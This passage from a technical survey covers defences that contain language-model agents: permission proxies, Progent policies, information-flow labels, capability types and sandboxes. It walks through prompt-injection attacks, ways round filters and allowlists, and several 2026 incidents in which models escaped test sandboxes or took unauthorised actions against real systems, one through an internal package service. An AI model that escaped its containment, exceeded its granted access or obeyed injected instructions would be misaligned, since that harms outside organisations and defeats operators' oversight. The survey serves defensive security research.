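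The proxy's median processing time was only about 1.5 milliseconds, and it refused no permitted calls in a test with harmless requests. Compared with the prompted allowlist, filtering raised Llama's success rate on those requests from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%.

Uppala reported zero unauthorised calls, but counted a call as unauthorised only if the tool lay outside the agent's domain. A payments agent that sent $5,000 to a thief would not have raised the count, because the proxy's labels apply to tools and not to the arguments a model gives them.

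### Permitted tools with harmful arguments

A list of permitted tools satisfies the adequacy premise only if every possible use of each tool is harmless. A tool that reports the weather may meet this condition, but a payment tool does not, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. A user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, and an attacker has planted an instruction elsewhere to pay someone else. The attack uses the same tool and the same amount as the real task, so any allowlist or limit on the amount that permits the real payment also permits the theft.

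Li and colleagues' ToolFence grants permission for particular uses of a tool. Before the agent reads any outside data, a separate model turns the user's request into a set of permissions. Each specifies a tool, how many times the agent may use it, and where each sensitive argument must come from. For example, permission to pay a bill allows one transfer of the stated amount to the recipient on the bill. Fixed code then checks every call against these permissions. The rules about where arguments come from are a form of information-flow control, which labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness.

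Li and colleagues measured how much the check on arguments contributes. On one benchmark with Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% without that check, while the agent's success at its own tasks hardly changed. In another test, a permission naming only the tool admitted 89% of 285 unauthorised calls. That figure is partly due to the researchers having added calls that came at the wrong stage of a task or repeated a finished one, which no list of tools could catch. With all the restrictions in place, the system admitted 1.75%.

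The five remaining calls came from a single task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. ToolFence correctly traced the account number to the user, but it could not detect that someone had deceived the user.

Its guarantee is also weaker than the fixed code suggests, because when the agent needs a tool that the original set omitted, an isolated model reviews the request and may grant it while the agent works. This helps with legitimate tasks. But on AgentLAB, attackers spread their instructions over many records until a harmful step looked like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewer sometimes approved permissions that were too broad. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of these attacks succeeded, which was the lowest rate among the eleven defences tested with that model but still too high to count as containment.

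### Progent's rules on tools and arguments

Progent gives developers a small language for writing rules about tools and their arguments. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions, and may specify what happens to a blocked call. Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message explaining the refusal so the agent can try something else. It checks the rules that forbid calls first, then those that allow them, and blocks any call that matches neither.

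Suppose a customer, Dana, complains about order A1047. A policy for the support agent in this style could be:

```
forbid  send_message  when text matches "[0-9]{16}"
allow   read_order    when order == "A1047"
allow   refund        when order == "A1047" and 0 < amount and amount <= 50
allow   send_message  when to == "dana@example.com"
```

The agent can refund $45 on Dana's order, but it can't refund $51 or issue a $45 refund on another customer's order. It can send messages only to Dana. The pattern in the first line blocks messages that contain 16 digits in a row, which could be a card number. A model could get around it by putting a space after every fourth digit, so the pattern protects fairly well against carelessness but poorly against an attacker. The refund rule applies to each call separately, so the shop still needs a limit on total refunds.

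A policy this narrow suits only one conversation, and writing one for every complaint by hand would be impractical. Progent therefore has a model write the first policy from the user's request, before it has seen any outside data, and propose changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues limit what this model can do with a solver. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

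A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy did not. Any other change needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink, even if an injection has taken over the model that writes the policies. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

When GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the policies, 1.0% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against Progent, compared with 39.9% against an unprotected agent. On the Agent Security Bench, another collection of attacks, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without Progent. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of permissions to imitate a careless user. The proof that permissions only shrink did not apply under this setting, so the results measure how well GPT-4o writes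 policies rather than what the solver guarantees.

No attack on AgentDojo succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. The reviewer was alert, and never allowed payments to arbitrary recipients or approved malicious addresses. On the Agent Security Bench, hand-written rules also stopped every attack. Most attacks that got past the automatic policies there used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell the two apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust.

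Progent doesn't prevent harm that the agent can do with the permissions its task requires. If a user asks for a hotel, for example, planted text may steer the agent to one that pays the attacker, and the booking will satisfy every rule. Shi and colleagues removed two such attacks from AgentDojo before testing. When Progent runs as a separate proxy, it also doesn't cover calls to tools built into the agent.

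### The confused deputy

A rule on arguments still has to reflect whose authority the agent is using. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a failure of this kind at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file in the directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the system let it overwrite the records.

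Every check had returned the correct result. The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the request came from the compiler. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties, with some authority from each, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using. A list of forbidden file names would not have been a good remedy, since someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared in the directory.

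A support agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it acts for whichever customer is writing but usually has the shop's access to all orders. If Dana gives the number of a neighbour's order, a rule that only checks whether the support agent may read orders will allow the call. AWS's sample rule for refunds has this weakness. It identifies the caller as "refund-agent", so anyone who can persuade that agent can obtain a refund of up to $499.99 with the agent's authority. Putting the customer's identity in the signed token helps, but a rule based only on the token and an order number can't establish who owns the order, so the order system has to check that.

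Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler, and the file's name alone would not grant access. In the shop, the program could give the agent a reference to Dana's order at the start of the conversation and accept no order numbers.

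Hardy's compiler was not compromised, so with separate capabilities it would have used the right one each time, but a language model influenced by a prompt injection might not. If the agent holds one capability for Dana's order and another for the shop's whole order book, an attacker can try to make it use the wrong one. Containment requires that the agent not hold the broader capability while it handles text from customers.

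The same applies to any agent it can call. Suppose the support agent can refund up to $50 but can also ask an accounting agent, which has no limit, to settle a complaint. The accounting agent then becomes the confused deputy, and the $50 limit no longer protects the shop. Uppala's proxy excludes this case by assumption. Under Lampson's rule of transitivity, a confined program may call only programs under the same confinement, so the accounting agent would have to work within the $50 limit whenever the support agent makes the request.

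## Keeping untrusted data from steering the agent

Hardy's compiler misused its authority even though nobody had tampered with its instructions. With a language-model agent, an attacker can supply instructions too, because the model receives its instructions and its data as a single sequence of text. If a complaint to the shop includes the sentence "the manager has approved this refund", the model may act on it as if the shop had written it. An attacker can also put a prompt injection in a web page, a file or a calendar entry that the agent later reads, without contacting the agent directly.

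In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasted prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can rule it out by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately. A language model has no separate input for data and predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

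Training a model to resist injections can make attacks less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that they fail, and it can backfire. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reported in November that training on more attacks had left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

David C recommends fixed code that limits what a misled model can do. David C also relays a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. A support agent reading Dana's message could then do only what Dana can do on the shop's website.

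### What six design patterns leave open

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text cannot trigger a consequential action after a model has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each pattern limits the tasks the agent can do in order to protect it. Untrusted text still has some influence in all six patterns.

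In the action-selector pattern, the model only picks an action from a fixed list to match a request, and it never sees the results. A shop's agent, for example, might show a link to the customer's last order or open the password settings. Text stored in the shop's records can't influence which action the model picks. The customer's message can, but the list contains only actions that the shop considers safe for any customer to trigger. The agent can't help with a request that the list doesn't cover.

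The plan-then-execute pattern lets the agent use results but makes it choose its actions beforehand. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Before reading the calendar, the model commits to two calls:

```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

Suppose an agent is asked to email the user's schedule to their boss, and the program fixes the recipient and the two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send the email, before the agent reads any entries. An injection in a calendar entry then can't add a third call or change the recipient. It can still change the email's text, so the boss may receive a false schedule or a request, seemingly from a colleague, to approve a payment.

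The recipient is safe here only because the user named him. If the user asks the assistant to notify "my regular collaborators" of a holiday, the assistant must work out the recipients from the mailbox, and anyone who emails the user can influence the list. General-purpose commands weaken the pattern further. A plan limited to finding and moving files can still put private files on a public drive if untrusted text determines which files are moved and where.

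As in Qi and colleagues' workflows, a fixed plan protects less if a model can use any tool within a step. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving each step only the tool it needs, so that a step for adding up costs cannot send email. The guide also covers agents that revise the plan when a step fails. If the planner reads the failed step's output, an attacker who can make a step fail can feed text to the planner, and the integrity premise no longer holds for the new plan.

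In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model without tools examines each document and returns a short answer in a fixed format. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers. If an agent is collecting this month's invoices to email to the accounts department, a malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats other files. Similarly, an applicant can use a malicious CV to raise their own score, but not to lower anyone else's.

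The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, generalises this separation. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Its answers go into variables that the privileged model can pass to tools by name without seeing their contents. The untrusted text still determines those contents, so if the plan is to send a message to an email address found in a document, the document's author chooses who receives it.

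In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a whole program, including any calls to quarantined models, before the agent reads untrusted data. The program can contain loops and conditions, so it can handle more tasks than a list of calls. Untrusted text can still alter the values that the program processes. If the program branches on one of those values, the text can determine which branch runs, but it can't add a new one.

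Context minimisation addresses injections in the user's own request. A customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote might add an instruction to offer a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the request from the model's context before the model writes a reply. The request still shapes the query, and that alone can cause harm. In one case study, a chatbot answers questions about a medicine by showing passages from its leaflet. A manipulative question can't make the chatbot invent a passage, but it might make it leave out the warnings about who should not take the medicine.

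*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) separates three requirements that help to sort these remaining problems. Instruction integrity means that every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user. Data-flow integrity restricts where data from each source may go. Judgment integrity means that the agent's reasoning serves the user's objectives. The six patterns mostly protect instruction integrity. An agent that reviews a scientific paper, for example, has to read it, and a sentence hidden in the paper can change the verdict from "reject" to "accept" without any forbidden tool call. In the terms used earlier, fixing the plan protects the integrity premise but does not guarantee adequacy, because an action that the program permits may carry out a judgment corrupted by an attacker.

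### Labels for secrecy and trust

The patterns fix in advance which model may read which text, while information-flow control determines this during the run, using labels attached to the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft.

In the simplest version, each piece of data has two labels, one marking it as trusted or untrusted and the other as public or secret. Data derived from several sources takes the most restrictive label of each kind, so combining a trusted, secret record with an untrusted, public web page gives an untrusted, secret result. A finer version replaces "secret" with a list of permitted readers, and combined data may go only to people on every list. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one file, and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both.

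A language model complicates this because nobody can tell exactly which parts of its context shaped an answer. Costa and colleagues therefore label the answer with the combination of everything in the context. If ⊔ stands for combining labels and the context holds messages m₁ to mₙ, then

label(answer) = label(m₁) ⊔ label(m₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(mₙ).

Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. It can apply two basic rules:

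- A consequential call may run only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data to a set of recipients R may run only if R ⊆ readers(data), meaning that every recipient is allowed to read it.

The rule on recipients doesn't stop an injection by itself, but it limits the damage, because a hijacked agent still can't send a confidential file directly to an outsider.

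With these rules alone, an agent would be of little use after opening its first email, since every later call would come from an untrusted context. FIDES avoids this by adapting the dual-model pattern. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The agent can proceed as follows:

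1. It reads the emails, whose contents go into a variable.
2. It asks a quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
3. If the answer is "yes", it has the quarantined model extract the details into a second variable.
4. It passes that variable to the calendar tool.

The "yes" comes from untrusted text, so the strict rule would block the event. But the answer carries only one bit, and FIDES records the type of each answer in its label, so a designer can write a looser rule that accepts yes-or-no answers. Under that rule, an attacker can still get a meeting created and choose its details, but has little ability to give the planner new instructions.

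### Measured security and task completion

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, whose 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent without label checks. Against FIDES with its checks turned off, 21 succeeded, because the planner could still open the variables that held injections. With the checks on, no injection succeeded against any of the agents.

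That zero means no attack broke the rules, and it depends on two choices by the researchers. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks on FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues examined such cases by hand and discounted them, partly because the benchmark had counted some blocked attempts as successes. They also discounted attacks that only altered text, without changing the agent's calls or leaking secrets. The example of the boss with the false schedule would fall into this category.

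They also labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This is sensible for an experiment, but a real designer has to label fields without knowing which ones attackers will use. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it sees a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were untrusted and stayed hidden from the agent, but the amounts counted as trusted, so the agent saw a large amount and changed the password, which the rules allowed. In a real bank, however, a stranger who sends a payment chooses the amount, so labelling it as trusted would break the accuracy premise.

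The checks were costly. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average across the four settings, checks cut the basic agent's success rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered 8 points of that. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage of FIDES over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. A better model makes fewer such mistakes, but it still can't complete tasks that the rules forbid. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which is what a prompt injection tries to make it do.

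### Flows that the labels miss

FIDES tracks data that the agent copies from one place to another, but not what the agent's choices reveal. Suppose the support agent reads a confidential note about a customer's credit and then sends either a voucher or an apology, depending on what the note says. Neither message contains the note, but a customer who knows the shop's habits can infer what it says.

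Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which permits this kind of leak. Let g be the combined effect of a particular sequence of tool calls on the stored data, and let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of that data that differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires g(d₁) and g(d₂) to have the same public part, but it doesn't restrict how the secrets influence which sequence the agent chooses. They accept this gap because closing it would more or less forbid an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading a secret.

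A more ambitious system can still miss some flows of information. CaMeL, built by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, follows the code-then-execute pattern and attaches labels to the values in the program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two wrong assumptions in it. First, CaMeL changed a variable's label only when the program assigned it a new value, but an unchanged variable can also reveal the outcome of a secret decision. Second, CaMeL ran its checks inside an ordinary loop that retried blocked programs. Whether a program was blocked reveals at most one bit, which most such systems tolerate, but CaMeL did not limit the number of retries, so these leaks could add up. The coverage premise failed because the loop was outside the label tracking.

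Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which every value has a label that every operation updates. They proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that changing only the secret inputs cannot change the probability of any public result, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The same holds for untrusted inputs and trusted results. The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a model writes during the run. A programmer who needs an exception has to write it as an explicit command, which an auditor can find. An exception about trust leaves the secrecy guarantee intact.

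An agent written in this language resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halves the share of tasks CaMeL completes. The two failures are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that information flows only as the labels and stated exceptions allow, not that these rule out everything the benchmark counts as an attack.

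### Whom these designs trust

Costa and colleagues assume that the user, the model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that an attacker cannot watch the exchange between the agent and the model. These assumptions suit an office assistant, whose user has no reason to attack their own mailbox, but not the shop, where a customer may want money they aren't owed. If the shop labels Dana's message as trusted, a false claim can lead to a refund, but if it labels the message as untrusted, the rule on consequential calls blocks every refund, including deserved ones. The shop then needs another source of authority, such as a limit on the amount or permission tied to Dana's own order.

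FIDES makes a larger assumption, that the planning model can be trusted. It labels a tool call as trusted when the model chose it in a context that contained only trusted text. The label doesn't depend on whether the model chose well. If training has given the model a harmful goal, or someone has replaced the model, it can make harmful calls even when its context contains only trusted text, and the check will allow them.

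The rule on recipients depends less on the model. It checks recipients against a list of permitted readers, so even a hostile planner can't send a secret file directly to an outsider. But a hostile planner could reveal secrets through its choice of actions, which explicit secrecy doesn't cover. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues also hid only untrusted data from the planner, so it could still see secrets in trusted data. If an outside company hosts the model, that company's computers receive those secrets.

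### A type checker for code from an untrusted model

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat the hosted model as a possible attacker and allow for the worst case, in which it cooperates fully with whoever wants the data. Their system, TACIT, has the model write programs in Scala 3, and a compiler checks each program before it runs.

In TACIT, capabilities like those Hardy proposed are ordinary program values that let their holder open a file, contact a server or run a command. The compiler records in each function's type which capabilities the function can use. A function from text to text that uses no capabilities has the type `String -> String`. If it can send mail through a capability called `mail`, its type becomes `String ->{mail} String`. The compiler infers this from the code, and a function that calls a mail-sending helper also gets `mail`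 in its type.

Secret data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`. A program can transform the contents only by handing the wrapper a function that uses no capabilities, and the result stays wrapped. If the shop kept card numbers this way, the compiler would treat two requests from the model as follows:

```
card.map(n => n.takeRight(4))        accepted: uses no capability
card.map(n => { mail.send(n); n })   rejected: uses "mail"
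```

The accepted line computes the last four digits. When the program prints the result, the person at the terminal sees the digits, but the model receives only "Classified(****)". The model can therefore write a program that handles the card number without receiving it.

Types also limit how long a permission lasts. A program requests access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects code that returns the capability from that block, even if the capability is hidden inside another function. Run-time checks block access to paths outside the folder. To stop programs from bypassing the types, TACIT forbids features such as unchecked type conversions and reflection, which lets a program inspect and manipulate its own parts. An error message could carry a secret out of the wrapper, so TACIT turns errors into ordinary values that it can wrap too.

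Sometimes the agent needs a language model to read the secret text, for instance to compare two confidential contracts and summarise the changes. TACIT can send the wrapped text to a second model that the user trusts, usually on the user's own machine, and the model's answer comes back wrapped. An injection in a contract could still distort the summary, but the call's type gives the second model no capabilities to act on the injected instructions.

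### How TACIT performed

Odersky and colleagues built a software project with a folder of secrets and ran 131 trials per model. In 120 trials, an ordinary task came with an injection. The other 11 were malicious requests, in which the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to have authority to see them. When the secrets were wrapped, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked any. Without the wrapper, Claude leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11, eight of which were malicious requests. The zeros follow from the design, as they did for Uppala's proxy, but without the wrapper the outcome depends much more on which model the user chooses.

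The wrapper didn't prevent useful work. Claude completed 99% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83% without it, though Odersky and colleagues suspect that the lower figure reflects limits on time and turns. In simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher when writing typed programs than when making ordinary tool calls. On a set of software repairs, MiniMax scored slightly lower with typed programs, at 41.7% compared with 43.3%.

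On AgentDojo, one injection succeeded in 1,926 trials with two other models. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended a different one, which the rules allowed. This result is weaker evidence for the types because Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT there only with CaMeL, not with the same models making ordinary tool calls, so it isn't clear how many attacks the compiler stopped. With o4-mini, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and CaMeL completed 81%.

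### What TACIT still has to trust

TACIT moves the model out of the trusted computing base, so safety depends more on the Scala compiler, the software that runs the compiled programs, and a library of about 1,000 lines through which programs reach files and networks. Each new use also needs a few hundred lines describing its tools. Some library code may use forbidden features if its author marks it as safe, and the author is then responsible for verifying that it is. If the optional second model is used, the service that runs it must also be trusted not to keep the secrets or pass them on.

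The core of the type system has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the restricted version of Scala that TACIT uses would need a further proof. The claim that a checked program can't leak therefore depends partly on careful engineering, whereas Garby and colleagues proved their theorem about the interpreter that runs the agent.

TACIT also doesn't cover covert channels of the kind Lampson described, such as a program whose running time depends on a secret's value.

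### Two claims of containment

The two threat models lead to different claims. FIDES supports the claim that no untrusted data the agent reads can cause a consequential call that the rules reserve for trusted contexts. This protects against outsiders, but the planning model could still do harm by itself. TACIT supports the claim that no program the model submits can send wrapped data anywhere that the capabilities forbid. This is containment in the sense defined at the start, though only for one kind of harm.

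Neither claim implies the other. TACIT lets untrusted text influence the model, and the model can use any capability it holds for a bad purpose. If the shop gives it a capability to refund up to $50, the types keep it within that limit and protect the card numbers, but a customer may still get an undeserved refund by lying to it. A shop that worries about both its customers and its model needs both kinds of rule. Zhou and colleagues show that one type system can express both. Their Haskell system uses an existing library for information-flow control and represents access to a folder as a value whose scope a program can narrow but not widen.

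None of these guarantees cover what happens inside an ordinary program that the agent starts. TACIT can restrict an agent to a list of named commands, but the compiler can't check what a command does once it is running, and Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical. They also explain that a sandbox alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent may be allowed both to read a private file and to contact its hosted model, and it could leak the file using only those two permissions.

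## Sandboxes and the incidents of 2026

TACIT's compiler can reject a program before it runs, but most coding agents write ordinary Python or shell scripts and start programs that other people compiled. The scaffold handles a single tool call, "run this script", and the script can then open files, start other programs and contact servers without another tool call. No checker can predict in every case what an arbitrary program will do, so inspecting the script beforehand isn't enough. The limit has to come from the layer below the scaffold that handles the script's own requests for files and connections.

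For example, the shop's script for calculating partial refunds can bypass the $50 check if it can read the payment service's password and connect to the service. A sandbox can hide the password from the script, block the connection, or both.

### Containers, virtual machines and network restrictions

Every program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files and send messages. A container uses the kernel to give a group of programs its own files, processes and network connections, separate from the rest of the machine. Containers start quickly and use few resources, so an operator can give each run of an agent a fresh one. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, and a flaw in how it handles a request can let code escape its container. The trusted computing base therefore includes the Linux kernel, whose source code runs to tens of millions of lines,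 although any one machine uses only part of it. Anderson was already unwilling to vouch for a few hundred thousand instructions. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a post by a container specialist, concludes that "containers don't contain" because kernels have vulnerabilities.

A virtual machine gives the code its own kernel, which runs on simulated hardware. Code that takes over this kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, it has to defeat the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines and divides the real hardware among them. A hypervisor can be much smaller than a full kernel, and researchers have proved some hypervisors free of whole classes of programming error. The remaining weak point is the processor. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) explains that the processor's caches and other internal structures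 can hold traces of both the hypervisor and the confined code, which may let the code infer what the hypervisor is doing. Such leaks are closely related to Lampson's covert channels.

Neither kind of sandbox determines by itself where the code may send data. For that, operators add a network restriction, usually a firewall or relay outside the sandbox with an allowlist of destinations. It depends on the firewall, on the person who configured it, and on every service on the list. Let N(x) be the set of machines that x may contact directly. If N(sandbox) contains only a service that supplies software packages, the sandbox seems to have access to one machine. But if code in the sandbox can get that service to pass on requests, its real reach is

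N(sandbox) ∪ N(package service),

and if the service fetches its packages from the internet, this may be the whole internet. The service then becomes a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Lampson's rule of transitivity would prevent this by confining the service as tightly as the sandbox.

### Guillotine and separate hardware

Mickens and colleagues propose Guillotine, a design that would run an AI model and the hypervisor on separate processor cores, with separate memory. The model's cores would have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. To use a network or a disk, the model would have to leave a request in a small shared area, where the hypervisor would examine it before contacting the device. The hypervisor could also pause the model's cores, inspect their contents and cut their power.

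Guillotine would confine the model's own computation, whereas an ordinary sandbox confines the scripts that an agent runs while the model runs elsewhere, often on another company's computers. The design assumes that the model is malicious and will study its surroundings to find a way out. It has six levels of isolation, and the most drastic measures are physical, such as disconnecting the network cables by machine or flooding the data centre. Important decisions would need a vote among several administrators, so that the model could not control the outcome by deceiving one of them. Mickens and colleagues also want laws that require potentially dangerous models to run on such hardware.

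Separate hardware would strengthen the integrity premise considerably, but the trusted computing base is still large, which includes the special processors, the hypervisor, the physical safeguards and a detector of misbehaviour. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box, but if it is a learned classifier, any limit that depends on its output is statistical. The adequacy premise also remains open, because a model allowed to send network messages can do harm with permitted messages, whichever core it runs on.

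### OpenAI's evaluations and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that models under test had acted against real computer systems. All three had been measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The test environment was therefore one of the few remaining limits on what the models could do. The causes and remedies differed in each case.

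OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models escaped the company's sandboxes in July. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could use an internal package service that did. OpenAI had tested this arrangement and assumed that the service would only supply packages. The models exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's customer data was unaffected. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs and began to rebuild its isolation systems.

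The "no internet access" rule held for the sandbox's direct connections, but the sandbox could still reach the internet through the package service. OpenAI had provided that service partly to reduce the sandboxes' direct contact with the outside. The boundary held only as long as the service resisted attack, so the service was part of the trusted computing base, whether or not anyone had listed it there.

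The boundary also failed to persist. An internal team had noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but those leading the security response in early July did not yet understand how much it mattered. They repaired the service, and the evaluations resumed with a boundary that models had already crossed. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning, which did not cover these evaluations, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Staff would then have had time to intervene, though only after the models had left the sandbox.

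### Anthropic's misconfigured test environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the test environments had left those environments connected to the internet, though Anthropic had assumed they were sealed. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of the problem, and later notified the organisations it could reach.

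Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did, and no barrier stopped them from using it. The three cases involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. This low rate is little reassurance, because each such run can affect an outside organisation.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case, from January 2026, in a set of runs that the July search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The missed set weakens any claim of containment, because it means Anthropic did not have a reliable list of which test environments could reach the internet. An operator has to test a connection directly to know that it is closed, because transcripts can only show what a model did with it.

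Anthropic also changed its mind about the models. In July it judged the cases to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models said they believed their targets were simulated. By September it thought their reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, behaved much the same when researchers altered the record to make the environment look more real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This question matters a great deal for deciding how far to trust the models, but less for the sandbox, since a closed connection would have contained them whatever they believed. Anthropic thinks none of the four cases would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

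### Intended internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI did not expect them to use this access against real people. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no evidence that they caused harm. It stopped the runs within an hour of discovering the problem, and is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring.

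The sandbox worked as configured, but agents misused the access it permitted. AISI found that none of them had tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* quotes a similar point from Anthropic, which saw no evidence of an escape from a secure environment. A stronger sandbox would therefore not have helped. The rules were inadequate because they allowed connections through which agents could do harm. People outside AISI stopped the most serious attempts, and AISI acknowledges that several cases were close and depended on those people's vigilance rather than on a technical barrier.

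AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A limit that is adequate only because the model is weak can become inadequate even if the operator leaves it unchanged. Strictly, such a limit is not containment in the sense used here, because it depends on what the learned part can output.

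Other cases of this kind followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The models had live web access, and website restrictions did not always stop them. In some cases Claude also got around limits in its web-fetching tool, which was part of the scaffold rather than the sandbox. Anthropic considers the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier cases. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

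### Evidence that sandboxes held

Only OpenAI's case involved models breaking through a network boundary that was in force, and there is some evidence that such breaches are uncommon. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated search of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations that used Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, the search found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources it was not supposed to access. Models had used various misconfigurations, but this did not compromise any system outside the sandbox.

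This is good evidence of what those models did in those environments, but weaker evidence of what they could have done, because most tasks give a model little reason to attack its sandbox. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a restricted environment during a test in which it was told to try. Anderson's remark about tiger teams also applies here, because a search that finds no escapes doesn't show whether the sandbox would withstand a model that was trying to get out.

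### Where the check runs

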